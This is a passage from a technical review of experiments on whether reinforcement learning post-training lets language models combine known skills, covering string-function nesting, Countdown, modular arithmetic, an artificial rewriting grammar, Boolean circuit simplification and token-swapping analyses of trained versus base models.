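Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as `func_16`. They taught the functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by rejection fine-tuning. The model wrote ten answers to each of 50,000 single-function problems, with the function's code in the prompt. The researchers then removed the code from the prompts and trained the model on about 116,000 correct answers, so it had to memorise what each name does.

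In the second stage, the prompts contain only names, and the functions can be nested. In the study, `func_16` removes repeated neighbouring letters. Suppose `func_9` appends a reversed copy of the string and `func_2` removes vowels. A problem with three functions is then

`func_2(func_9(func_16("hess")))`

The innermost function runs first and turns "hess" into "hes". Appending the reverse gives "hesseh", and `func_2` then removes the vowels to give "hssh". The order of the functions affects the result. Without `func_2`, the original order gives "hesseh", but swapping the other two functions turns "hess" into "hesssseh" and then into "heseh".

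The researchers split the functions into two groups. They trained the model on nested problems from one group and tested it on nested problems from the other. The model had already learned each function in the test but had not been trained to nest it. The reward depended only on the final string.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
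| Rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on problems that combine two functions raised accuracy on problems that nest four functions from 1% to about 15%. Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90% but hardly helped with nested functions.

However, the model did not learn to nest functions to arbitrary depth. Its 64% accuracy on two functions corresponds to 80% per function. At that rate, it should solve 51% of problems with three functions and 41% with four, about two to three times what it achieved. One reason may be that several functions lengthen the string, which makes the next step harder.

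Rejection fine-tuning did badly even at the depth used in training, possibly because a model can sometimes skip a function and still get the right answer. For example, `func_16` leaves "tihe" unchanged because no letter repeats. Rejection fine-tuning reinforces such shortcuts when they give the right answer but, unlike GRPO, never penalizes them when they give a wrong one.

The failures fit this explanation. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to classify answers to three-function problems. Before the second stage, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting and more than 35% misread it. Rejection fine-tuning barely changed these shares. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, no answer ignored the nesting and 28.1% were correct. Another 55% failed only because the model got a single function wrong.

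The results of repeated sampling also differed from what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the trained model when both were given more attempts. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

### Whether nesting was new to the model

These results show that the model learned to do something its starting version almost never did. But that version was a Llama model that had just been trained to imitate more than a hundred thousand answers that each applied exactly one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. Llama had probably also seen many nested function calls in code during pretraining. Reinforcement learning may therefore have restored an ability that the imitation training had suppressed. Abdulsalam and colleagues'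 objection to experiments with pretrained models applies here too. Giving the original Llama model nested problems with the code in the prompt would help show whether it could already solve them.

Yuan and colleagues' strongest evidence for a general skill comes from the number game Countdown. They taught a model the basic skills for both Countdown and string problems, then applied reinforcement learning only to the string problems. On Countdown problems with three numbers, accuracy was about 17% before reinforcement learning, 20% after practice on single string functions, and 35% after practice that included nested ones. With four numbers, the model that had practiced on nested functions reached about 6%, while the others stayed near zero. A model that had learned to nest string functions but had no training in Countdown's basic skills failed completely at the game.

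This transfer is surprising because Countdown requires searching for the right operations, whereas the string problems list them. The model may have learned something general about combining steps, or it may just have lost a tendency to stop after one step, which would help in both tasks.

### When reinforcement learning could not start a combination

Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their task is arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so 7 + 10 gives 6. Invented symbols replace the digits so that the model can't rely on familiar sums. The model must either apply a list of operations to a starting number or work back from the result to find the starting number.

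Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on 2,048 worked examples with two to five steps. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, and backward reasoning undoes them from the end. The researchers trained some versions only on forward reasoning, some only on backward reasoning, and others on both. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine steps.

| Reasoning in the examples | Before reinforcement learning | After practice on 2–5 steps | After practice on 6–9 steps |
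|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model with both strategies learned within about 40 training steps which one suits each problem. The models with one strategy never found the other. After the harder practice, the backward model solved 96.0% of the problems whose answer is the starting number but only 11.6% of those whose answer is the result, barely more than the 9% expected from random guessing among eleven numbers.

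The researchers then joined problems so that each part after the first uses the previous answer. In one example, with the digits restored, the first part is 5x₁ = 5, so x₁ = 1, and the second is x₂ + x₁ = 1, so x₂ = 0. When the worked examples included two-part problems, reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts improved accuracy substantially. Without those two-part problems, the same training brought no improvement, although the model could solve each kind of part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's ability to combine skills but does not teach it from scratch. They describe their result as "in tension" with that of Yuan and colleagues.

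### What might explain the conflict

The most likely explanation is that the models had different success rates at the start of training. Yuan and colleagues' model practised on two-function problems, some of which it could already solve. If 10% of its answers were correct, 81% of its groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer to reinforce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained their model on problems with three to five parts from the start, with eight answers per group.

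The reward in their task may have been misleading as well as rare. A model that guesses among the eleven possible results is right one time in eleven, and 53% of groups of eight guesses contain at least one correct answer. Training would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. In Yuan and colleagues' task, the answer is a string, which a model is much less likely to get right by chance.

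The studies differ in other ways that could matter. Llama-3.1-8B is about five times as large as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Nested calls are common in computer code, while the chained symbol problems have an unfamiliar format. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, unlike Yuan and colleagues, also penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. Starting Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model on two-part problems, without worked examples of them, would directly test the reward explanation.

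In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) gave Qwen3-8B three pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after a transformation, and asked it for the program that performs the transformation. The program can use 119 basic operations, such as rotating or mirroring a grid. After training on single operations only, the model produced no correct program in 512 attempts at each of 500 two-step problems, so reinforcement learning had no correct programs to reinforce. Even after reinforcement learning on problems that included combinations, the model solved at most 1% of two-step problems within 64 attempts.

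This figure rose to 18.3% on average when 100 suitable two-step examples were added to the training before reinforcement learning, and to 33.6% with 250 examples. For a model trained on 100 examples, reinforcement learning added 2.1 points at 64 attempts and produced no detectable gain at 512, which looks like sharpening. Partial credit for partly correct programs didn't help either.

The two-step examples worked only if they needed two steps. Mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can solve that problem with one operation. After training on 100 examples that reduce to one step like this, the model solved at most 1% of the two-step test problems. In the string task, doubling every letter and then removing repeats similarly gives the same result as removing repeats alone.

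Ma and Anand's task is also harder for reasons unrelated to rewards. The model had to work out which operations to combine and, in the main experiments, write the program without reasoning first, whereas Yuan and colleagues' prompts name the functions and their order. Both studies can therefore be right, because following a given combination and discovering one are different skills.

### Longer puzzles and unfamiliar patterns

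Countdown requires the model to choose how to combine operations. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses it to distinguish two abilities that tests of nesting depth measure together: solving longer problems by repeating a familiar procedure, and solving problems of familiar length by arranging known operations in an unfamiliar way.

The researchers replaced the numbers in each solution with letters, so that 9/3 + 1 becomes the pattern A/B + C, and treated equivalent expressions as one pattern. There are 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four. Ordinary Countdown collections contain mostly addition and subtraction, so they built a more balanced set. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three and four numbers.

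The models did learn to solve longer puzzles. The 1.5B model's chance of solving a five-number puzzle within 32 attempts rose from 2% to 68%, and its chance of solving a six-number puzzle rose from 1% to 41%. With a single attempt, the trained model solved only 36% of five-number puzzles and 10% of six-number puzzles.

To test performance on unfamiliar patterns, Park and colleagues removed A/B + C and 14 related four-number patterns from training. Before and after training, they sampled 1,024 answers to each of ten test puzzles per pattern, or 10,240 answers per pattern.

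| Pattern left out of training | Correct uses before | Correct uses after |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |

The base model had written all of these patterns somewhere in its answers, but rarely where they solved the puzzle, so training taught the model when to use them. This is better evidence of recombination than longer puzzles are. But the base model could hardly solve any four-number puzzle, so its zero scores do not show that it was especially weak at these patterns. Also, because the reward depends only on the value, some training puzzles may have had a second solution that used an omitted pattern.

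Among puzzles of the same length, accuracy depended heavily on the structure of the solution. In 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, for example, a model writing from left to right has to commit to "8 ÷" before it writes the complicated part. When the last operation was a division, the 1.5B model was right 61% of the time with solutions of this kind, 77% when the complicated part came first, and 88% when the work was split evenly between the two sides.

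Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to plan ahead. When they had a model write the operation before both of its inputs, as in `div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3)))`, the order of the parts mattered little, as their explanation predicts. The effect was weaker in the 7B model. For solutions ending in a subtraction, that model did slightly better when the complicated part came second (86% against 84%).

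### Practising skills separately or together

If models can recombine skills, developers might save effort by training each skill separately. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this with data structures, the ways programs organise information. A single-skill problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem would then ask it to delete the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

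The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 30 steps on either single operations or combined problems, with problem lengths of 5 to 10, and tested them on lengths up to 30. Training on combined problems improved performance on both kinds, while training on single operations did little for combined problems. The difference grew when problems mixed insertions and deletions, and it was largest when the model had to build two branches separately and merge them. On those branching problems, the copy trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero on combined problems. Two other models showed the same asymmetry on mixed insertions and deletions.

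He and colleagues explain part of this with a bound:

probability of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single-skill problems, and C measures how well those problems cover the situations that arise within a combined one. In general, C is at least the number of steps, so with an error rate of 1% and 30 steps, the bound is at least 30%. If some situations are rare in the single-skill problems, C can be far larger, and a low error rate on those problems then guarantees nothing about combined ones. It is easier to infer single-skill performance from combined performance, because a model that solves combined problems must at least get their first steps right.

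The comparison is still biased towards combined practice in two ways. Each combined problem contains several operations, so the model practises more operations in the same number of training steps. On the branching task, the models could already perform the single skills almost perfectly, so the copy trained on those skills with GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. The result shows that near-perfect single skills are not enough, but it is a poor test of what practising them can achieve.

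Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found a similar asymmetry on an extended version of the string task. Their problems vary both the functions and which earlier result each function receives. Reinforcement learning on combined problems gave the same accuracy on single functions as training on those functions directly, and it also generalized to new combinations. When the researchers left a function out of reinforcement learning, practising it alone did not make up for the omission, but practising combinations that used it did. Their models had imitated combined solutions before reinforcement learning, so the results are also compatible with Krishnamurthy and colleagues' view.

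Yuan and colleagues use the same asymmetry to explain why *OMEGA* found little transfer to combined mathematical skills. Its models practised the skills separately, so the reward did not encourage combining them.

### From puzzles to mathematics

Skills from one field might also combine with knowledge from another. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, 2026) trained a 7B OLMo-3 model on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on mathematics. The model had learned mathematics earlier, but the puzzle training included none. They first trained it to imitate a DeepSeek reasoning model's correct puzzle solutions, then trained it on puzzles with GSPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In one version, they added a reward bonus for correct answers containing tokens to which the model had assigned low probability before reinforcement learning.

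| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, one attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% |

Puzzle training as a whole helped. Between the first row and the last, the model gained 29 of the 100 OlymMATH-Hard problems and lost 5. But nearly all the gain on AIME came from imitation, before any reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek solutions may have taught the model to reason at length, which would help with mathematics whether or not it learned to combine skills.

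The evidence for reinforcement learning itself is weaker. It increased the number of problems solved on OlymMATH-Hard by six. The version with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version missed, but failed on 9 that the ordinary version solved. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 23% of the time.

Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label each passage of a trace as planning, calculating, checking, backtracking and so on. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking grew from an average of 3.2 passages to 6.6. Tentative guesses fell by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The model was putting familiar steps into longer sequences, a weak form of recombination, but it made fewer of the fresh starts that Wang and colleagues credit for later gains. The bonus restored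 backtracking to its earlier level.

### Following a plan and finding one

The string and Countdown experiments give good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model reliable at combinations it almost never carried out before, including some it did not practise. Sharpening on the practised problems alone would not explain the improvement on unpractised combinations. The evidence also suggests that combined problems have to appear in training and that the model has to solve some of them at the start. None of these experiments shows a model acquiring a missing component skill. When He and colleagues tested their models on tasks that needed an additional skill, performance improved only modestly.

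Choosing a method for a proof is harder than most of these tasks. The 25 string functions form 625 ordered pairs, but the model never has to search them because the prompt names the pair. A comparable hint for DeepSeek's square-root problem would be "treat *a* as the unknown, apply the quadratic formula, then solve for *x*", which would leave only the algebra. Countdown leaves the choice to the model, but it offers just four operations, and the model can check any attempt immediately. A mathematician has no complete list of methods and may work for a long time before learning whether one will succeed.

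*Composition-RL* (2026) uses problems closer to ordinary ones. It joins pairs of existing problems with checkable answers, trains models on the pairs and tests them on chains of three. Training on pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4B model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30B model. However, the prompt still sets out the parts to be solved.

Park and colleagues also studied proofs that begin by splitting the task in two, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In the worked examples used to train Goedel-Prover-V2-32B before reinforcement learning, 35% of these proofs left most of the work to the second part, and 51% split it evenly. In the finished model's proofs of problems from the same collection, the shares were 29% and 56%. The model from before reinforcement learning was not available, so some of the shift could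 have come from learning to imitate the worked examples. Even if reinforcement learning caused all of it, the model would only be favoring some familiar proof structures over others, as sharpening predicts.

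## An experiment in which every reasoning step can be checked

The experiments on combining skills mostly score final answers, so a model can earn credit for a combination it never carried out correctly. Checking the steps of ordinary mathematical text is unreliable. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labeled the errors in solutions to school word problems, and its labels matched human ones only 57.8% of the time. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoid this problem by using an artificial language in which a program can classify every step. They also pretrained their own model, so they know its training data contained only single steps.

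### Rewriting words

The language has 20 letters, and each letter has one to three rules for replacing it with a longer string. Three rules are enough for an example:

- a → bc
- b → dff
- c → ae

Applying a rule forwards is an expansion, and applying it backwards is a contraction. No two rules produce the same string, so "ae" can only contract to "c". The model writes each step on a line of its own, with the word before the step, the rule and its position, and the word after. Contracting "bae" to "a" takes two lines:

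```
bae | 1 2 C c>ae | bc
bc | 0 1 C a>bc | a
```

The numbers mark the first and last letters that the step replaces, counting from 0, and C stands for contraction.

The researchers pretrained a small transformer, with roughly 38 million parameters, on random chains of 5 to 50 such steps. These chains mixed expansions and contractions and had no goal. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on a task with a goal. They expanded a single letter several times and gave the model the resulting word, which it had to contract back to the original letter.

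The reward is 1 if the lines have the right format, each line starts with the word that ended the previous one, and the last line ends with the right letter. Otherwise it is 0. The checker does not test whether the steps follow the rules, so a response that meets these conditions gets a reward of 1 even if some of its steps are invalid.

The model has only 256 tokens for its answer. It can solve a level 1 problem within this limit by contracting one rule at a time. The shortest such solution is one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and so on up to level 5. Training used only the first three levels, with 60% of the problems from level 1.

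### Four kinds of contraction

A program compares every contraction the model writes with the known rules and sorts it into one of four kinds:

- A **primitive** contraction applies one rule, as in "ae" to "c".
- A **macro** contraction does the work of several successive contractions in one step. "Bae" to "a" merges "ae" to "c" with "bc" to "a".
- A **parallel** contraction applies independent rules at the same time, as in "dffae" to "bc".
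- A **spurious** contraction is anything else, such as "bde" to "a", which the three rules do not allow.

Shortcuts reduce the number of lines in a solution. Contracting "dffae" to "a" takes three lines with primitive contractions, two if the first contraction is parallel, and one with a macro. A model that learns valid shortcuts can therefore fit an otherwise overlong solution into 256 tokens.

### From single steps to macros

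Before reinforcement learning, the model solved few of the problems that exceed the limit. The table gives its results on 16 problems per level.

| Level | Steps beyond the limit | Solved within 64 attempts | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although it had not practised on either level. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) on the same kinds of problem improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. GRPO's lead was largest on the hardest problems. The training curves for both methods are averages over three runs.

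The base model solved only three problems at level 2 and one at level 3, where solutions made only of primitive contractions do not fit. Those answers must have contained a shortcut, valid or not, so the model already wrote shortcuts occasionally. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened individual shortcuts and combined them into complete solutions that the base model never produced in 32,768 attempts at the two hardest levels.

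Successful answers early in training consisted mostly of primitive contractions. Macros began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered primitive contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later. This order resembles the two phases that Wang and colleagues describe in ordinary language, but here a program identified the steps. Comparing the counts understates the change, because each macro replaces at least two primitive contractions.

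The model found new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end of training, most of the macros in its answers had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. Some growth in reuse is inevitable as the list of known macros gets longer, but the model trained with RFT found fewer macros and reused them less.

Reuse alone does not show that the model learned a general way of merging steps. The published grammar has 38 rules, which allow only about 200 two-step macros, few enough for the model to memorise one by one. Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out memorisation with this grammar, which is one reason they also ran a test with Boolean circuits.

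### Why GRPO drops invalid shortcuts

Based on the step counts, the GRPO model wrote more valid macros and parallel contractions than the RFT model, and far fewer spurious ones. The RFT model also wrote plenty of shortcuts, but many were spurious, and the spurious share stayed high throughout training. GRPO's larger number of good shortcuts therefore isn't explained simply by trying more of them.

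The advantages that GRPO assigns suggest a reason. Suppose n of the G answers to a problem are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of √((G − n)/n), and each wrong one has −√(n/(G − n)). If a shortcut appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones, the advantages of the answers containing it add up to

√((G − n)/n) × k⁺ − √(n/(G − n)) × k⁻ = √(n(G − n)) × [k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)]

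The square root on the right is positive, so the sign depends on the bracket, which is the shortcut's frequency among correct answers minus its frequency among wrong ones. GRPO makes the shortcut more likely if this difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In the earlier example with three correct answers out of eight, suppose an invalid shortcut appears in one correct answer and four wrong ones. Its total advantage is 3.87 × (1/3 − 4/5), or −1.81, so GRPO discourages it. A valid macro that appears in two correct answers and one wrong one has a total of 3.87 × (2/3 − 1/5), or +1.81. RFT would copy all three correct answers, including the one with the invalid shortcut.

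This argument only partly explains the difference between RFT and GRPO, because imitating the three correct answers should also make the invalid shortcut rarer. The shortcut appears in five of the model's eight answers but in only one of the three that RFT copies, so the training examples contain it less often than the model writes it. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT moves the model in the same direction as the basic policy gradient. They attribute the difference to finite samples. With only four answers per problem, RFT may have a single correct answer to copy, and that answer may contain the shortcut. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require another run, such as one in which GRPO ignores the wrong answers.

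The paper also describes the prompt inconsistently. In the main text, it contains only the word to contract, but in an appendix it also contains the target letter. If the prompt includes the target, the model could earn the reward every time by writing that letter in a single invalid step, and it would be remarkable that GRPO did not converge on this shortcut. Without the target, a jump to a random letter would succeed only about once in 20 tries. Most invalid steps would then lead to a wrong answer, so a preference for valid steps would be much less surprising.

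The scores at levels 4 and 5 depend on the final letter, so they could include answers with invalid steps. Such answers are unlikely to account for most of GRPO's gain, because the share of spurious contractions is low, but a count of fully valid solutions would be better evidence.

### What pretraining has to supply

Because the researchers generated the pretraining data, they could change it and repeat the experiment. They varied how strongly the random chains favoured contractions. If three expansions and one contraction are possible at some point, equal weights make the next step a contraction 25% of the time. The study's usual weight of 4 for contractions raises this to 57%.

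Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed macros or parallel contractions, while models pretrained with higher weights developed more of them, and earlier. But a higher weight produces both more contractions overall and more contractions in a row. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a control dataset with about as many contractions as the dataset with weight 2, but in shorter runs. The model pretrained on it behaved like the model with weight 1, so having enough contractions in the data was not sufficient, and having them in sequence mattered.

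Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining must organise single steps into procedures, which reinforcement learning can then compress. A simpler explanation is that the task requires an unbroken series of contractions, so a model that has seen such series may start with more correct answers, which gives GRPO more to reinforce. Comparing models with equal starting accuracy but different pretraining would help distinguish the two explanations.

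*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows the importance of early successes more clearly. Qu taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that mixed them, even with 64 attempts.

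GRPO did not help two of the models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it raised the score of the third, Gemma-3-1B, from 0% to 47.6%. Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning, according to the logs. After the two Qwen models had imitated 100 mixed examples, GRPO raised their scores too, from 6.4% to 45.2% and from 4.6% to 31.1%. A model that scores zero on test problems can therefore still have rare successes that training can start from, and the same caution applies to the 0% in the grammar experiment.

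### Boolean circuits

To test whether a larger model can learn shortcuts that work as general rules, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values. A ⊕ B is true when exactly one of A and B is true, so B ⊕ B is always false. If a circuit sets g₁ = B ⊕ B and g₂ = A ⊕ g₁, the model can first reduce g₁ to 0 (false) and then g₂ to A. A macro combines these two steps, turning A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) directly into A.

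The researchers replaced the names of the operations with unfamiliar tokens. They first trained the model on examples that explain these tokens and remove one operation at a time. None of these examples showed the macros they later analysed. They then trained the model with GRPO, using a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens. As in the grammar, the harder circuits require the model to save one to four lines.

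Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at the four harder levels. A program confirmed that every step in these solutions was valid, and each solution used at least one macro. This check avoids the uncertainty about invalid steps that affects the grammar scores.

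The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not succeed by memorising strings. The researchers also counted how often the model applied each general rule correctly on circuits where that rule was relevant. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Rule | Required during GRPO | Circuits with correct use |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
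| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The 7 of 9 is evidence of transfer, but only to a similar case, because the rule contains Y ⊕ Y, which the model had already learned to remove in another setting. Although training did not require the rule, the model may sometimes have used it during training and earned a reward. The model never applied the last rule, which has a different structure, and this limits the claim of transfer. But the last rule is a standard law of Boolean algebra that was very probably in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data, so the model's failure to apply it also suggests that it was not simply recalling textbook laws.

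### Objections to earlier experiments

Besides objecting to the use of a pretrained model in the string-function experiment by Yuan and colleagues, Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that the experiment could not show what kind of pretraining makes combination possible. They also object that it tested the conversion of inputs into outputs, whereas reasoning models often depend on a long written procedure.

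The grammar experiment avoids all these problems because the researchers controlled the pretraining and could inspect every step. But the Boolean test, like the string experiment with Llama, starts from a pretrained model, so training on single steps may have suppressed an ability that GRPO then restored. A fairer baseline would be to explain the unfamiliar tokens to the original model and ask it to simplify circuits in as few lines as possible.

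### Shorter solutions and new strategies

Most of these problems are hard because of the strict token limit. The Boolean model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose solutions fit within the limit, so it could probably have solved many of the longer ones step by step with more tokens. GRPO clearly expanded the set of circuits the model could simplify in 128 tokens, but not necessarily the set it could simplify with a longer limit. The grammar results are harder to interpret because the base model failed on 6 of 16 problems even when a full solution fit. Repeating both tests with a longer limit for the starting models would show how much of the gain comes from fitting solutions into fewer tokens.

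In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human chess games, trained them to imitate synthetic reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning to puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning increased the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it did the same for correct moves that had been nearly absent. This evidence does not depend on fitting a solution into fewer steps. Reinforcement learning did more than strengthen the models' most likely answers, but a rare move can become common without the model learning a new procedure.

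Language models trained on mathematics are usually pushed toward longer answers, unlike the models in the grammar experiment, because their length limits are generous and longer answers often help. *Re²* examined examples from ordinary reinforcement learning and attributed the growing length to more self-reflection, error correction and changes of strategy. These behaviours add steps to a trace, whereas macros shorten it by merging steps.

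Penalising length does not necessarily teach models to merge steps. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), several kinds of length penalty shortened reasoning by only 0% to 6%, mostly by trimming the longest traces. *Anti-Length Shift* shortened answers much more by cutting off unusually long ones to problems that the model solved every time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer to AIME 2024 problems shrank by 78%, while accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. Since the method targets redundant text on easy problems, much of the reduction probably came from dropping unnecessary checks.

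Merging steps does not require reinforcement learning either. Liu, Guo and colleagues (*Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, 2024) asked models to solve problems in fewer steps, kept the correct answers and trained new models on them alongside the full solutions. On an algebra task with invented symbols, Llama 2's average solution fell from 3.19 to 2.43 steps, while accuracy remained about 99.8%. Imitation can therefore teach a model to merge steps when researchers ask for shorter solutions and the model can already produce some. The grammar experiment is a harder test because nobody asked for shortcuts and the model had to discover them under a limit.

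The preference for valid steps may not carry over to ordinary language. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that the written reasoning's influence on the answer fell during training in 19 of 40 tasks. On one set of matrix problems, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. If a model can find the answer without its written steps, training puts little pressure on those steps to stay valid. The grammar model, however, mostly reaches the answer through the words it writes.

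The grammar experiment is still some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures from parts that a model already has, but these procedures may not be strategies. A student who goes from 3(x + 2) = 15 straight to x = 3 has merged two steps but has not found a different way to solve the equation. Wang and colleagues would count such a step as execution, and it would not match their list of planning phrases. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare macros to lemmas and standard manoeuvres in mathematics. The comparison fits the Boolean rule X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X, which works for any expressions, better than the rule that turns "bae" into "a", which works for one string. Even the Boolean rule only speeds up a simplification that the model could already do, while exchanging *a* and *x* in DeepSeek's square-root problem turns a hard equation into an easy one.

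## Experiments that swap tokens or steer activations

Researchers cannot check every step of reasoning in ordinary language as a program does in the artificial grammar, but they can test which decisions matter. Because training curves can rise together without a causal link, they intervene, changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. If changing a few decisions in a base model's answers raises its accuracy to the trained model's level, those decisions are enough to produce the gain. Researchers can also undo a few decisions in the trained model's answers to see whether the gain disappears, which would show that it depends on them.

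Some of these experiments swap tokens in the text. Others alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token.

### How many positions change

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Meng, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one with DAPO and one, called SimpleRL, with GRPO. They let each trained model answer AIME problems. At every position in its answers, they gave the trained model and the base model the same preceding text and compared their next-token probabilities, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

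JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if the models assign the same probabilities and at most 0.69. If the base model gives "so" a probability of 90% and "but" 10%, while the trained model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.10. The researchers call a divergence above 0.10 high.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. These figures include only enough of the most likely tokens to reach 70% of the total probability. If a token has a probability of 75% in one model and 99% in the other, it is the only one kept in both, and the divergence counts as zero. This inflates the number of unchanged positions, but the changes were similarly sparse when the researchers used estimates of the full probabilities.

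When the researchers trained the same base model to imitate 42,000 examples from a DeepSeek-R1 collection, many more positions changed, so sparse change is not a general result of further training.

The largest changes in token probabilities tended to come near the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its result. Numbers and operators rarely changed. Function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations changed more often, but the word alone didn't reliably predict a change. "The" was among the most frequent words at strongly changed positions, yet most of its occurrences showed little change. A fixed list of phrases would therefore miss many of these positions. So would a search for forking tokens, because DAPO also changed some choices the base model had been confident about.

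### Swapping tokens in both directions

To test whether the changed positions matter, Meng and colleagues had the base model write an answer and compared the two models at each step. Wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold, the trained model chose the next token, and then the base model continued. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's choices into the trained model's answers. The counts in the table are averages per answer and exclude swaps that did not change the token.

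| Trained model and test | Trained model's tokens in base answers | Effect on accuracy | Base model's tokens in trained answers | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% to over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% to under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
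| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% to under 4.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to produce or remove SimpleRL's whole gain. DAPO's larger gain required more swaps, but these made up at most about a tenth of the text.

This result follows partly from the method. Where two models give the same probabilities, it makes no difference which one generates the token, so a mixture that uses the trained model wherever the two differ substantially is almost the trained model itself. The mixture's success shows that the many small differences that remain have little combined effect, which was not obvious in advance, but it is weaker evidence of what the base model can do alone.

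A variant that limits the number of swaps is more informative, because the base model then has to finish the answer itself. Accuracy rose smoothly with the number of swaps, and even the first few brought a measurable gain, so the base model can use a better start.

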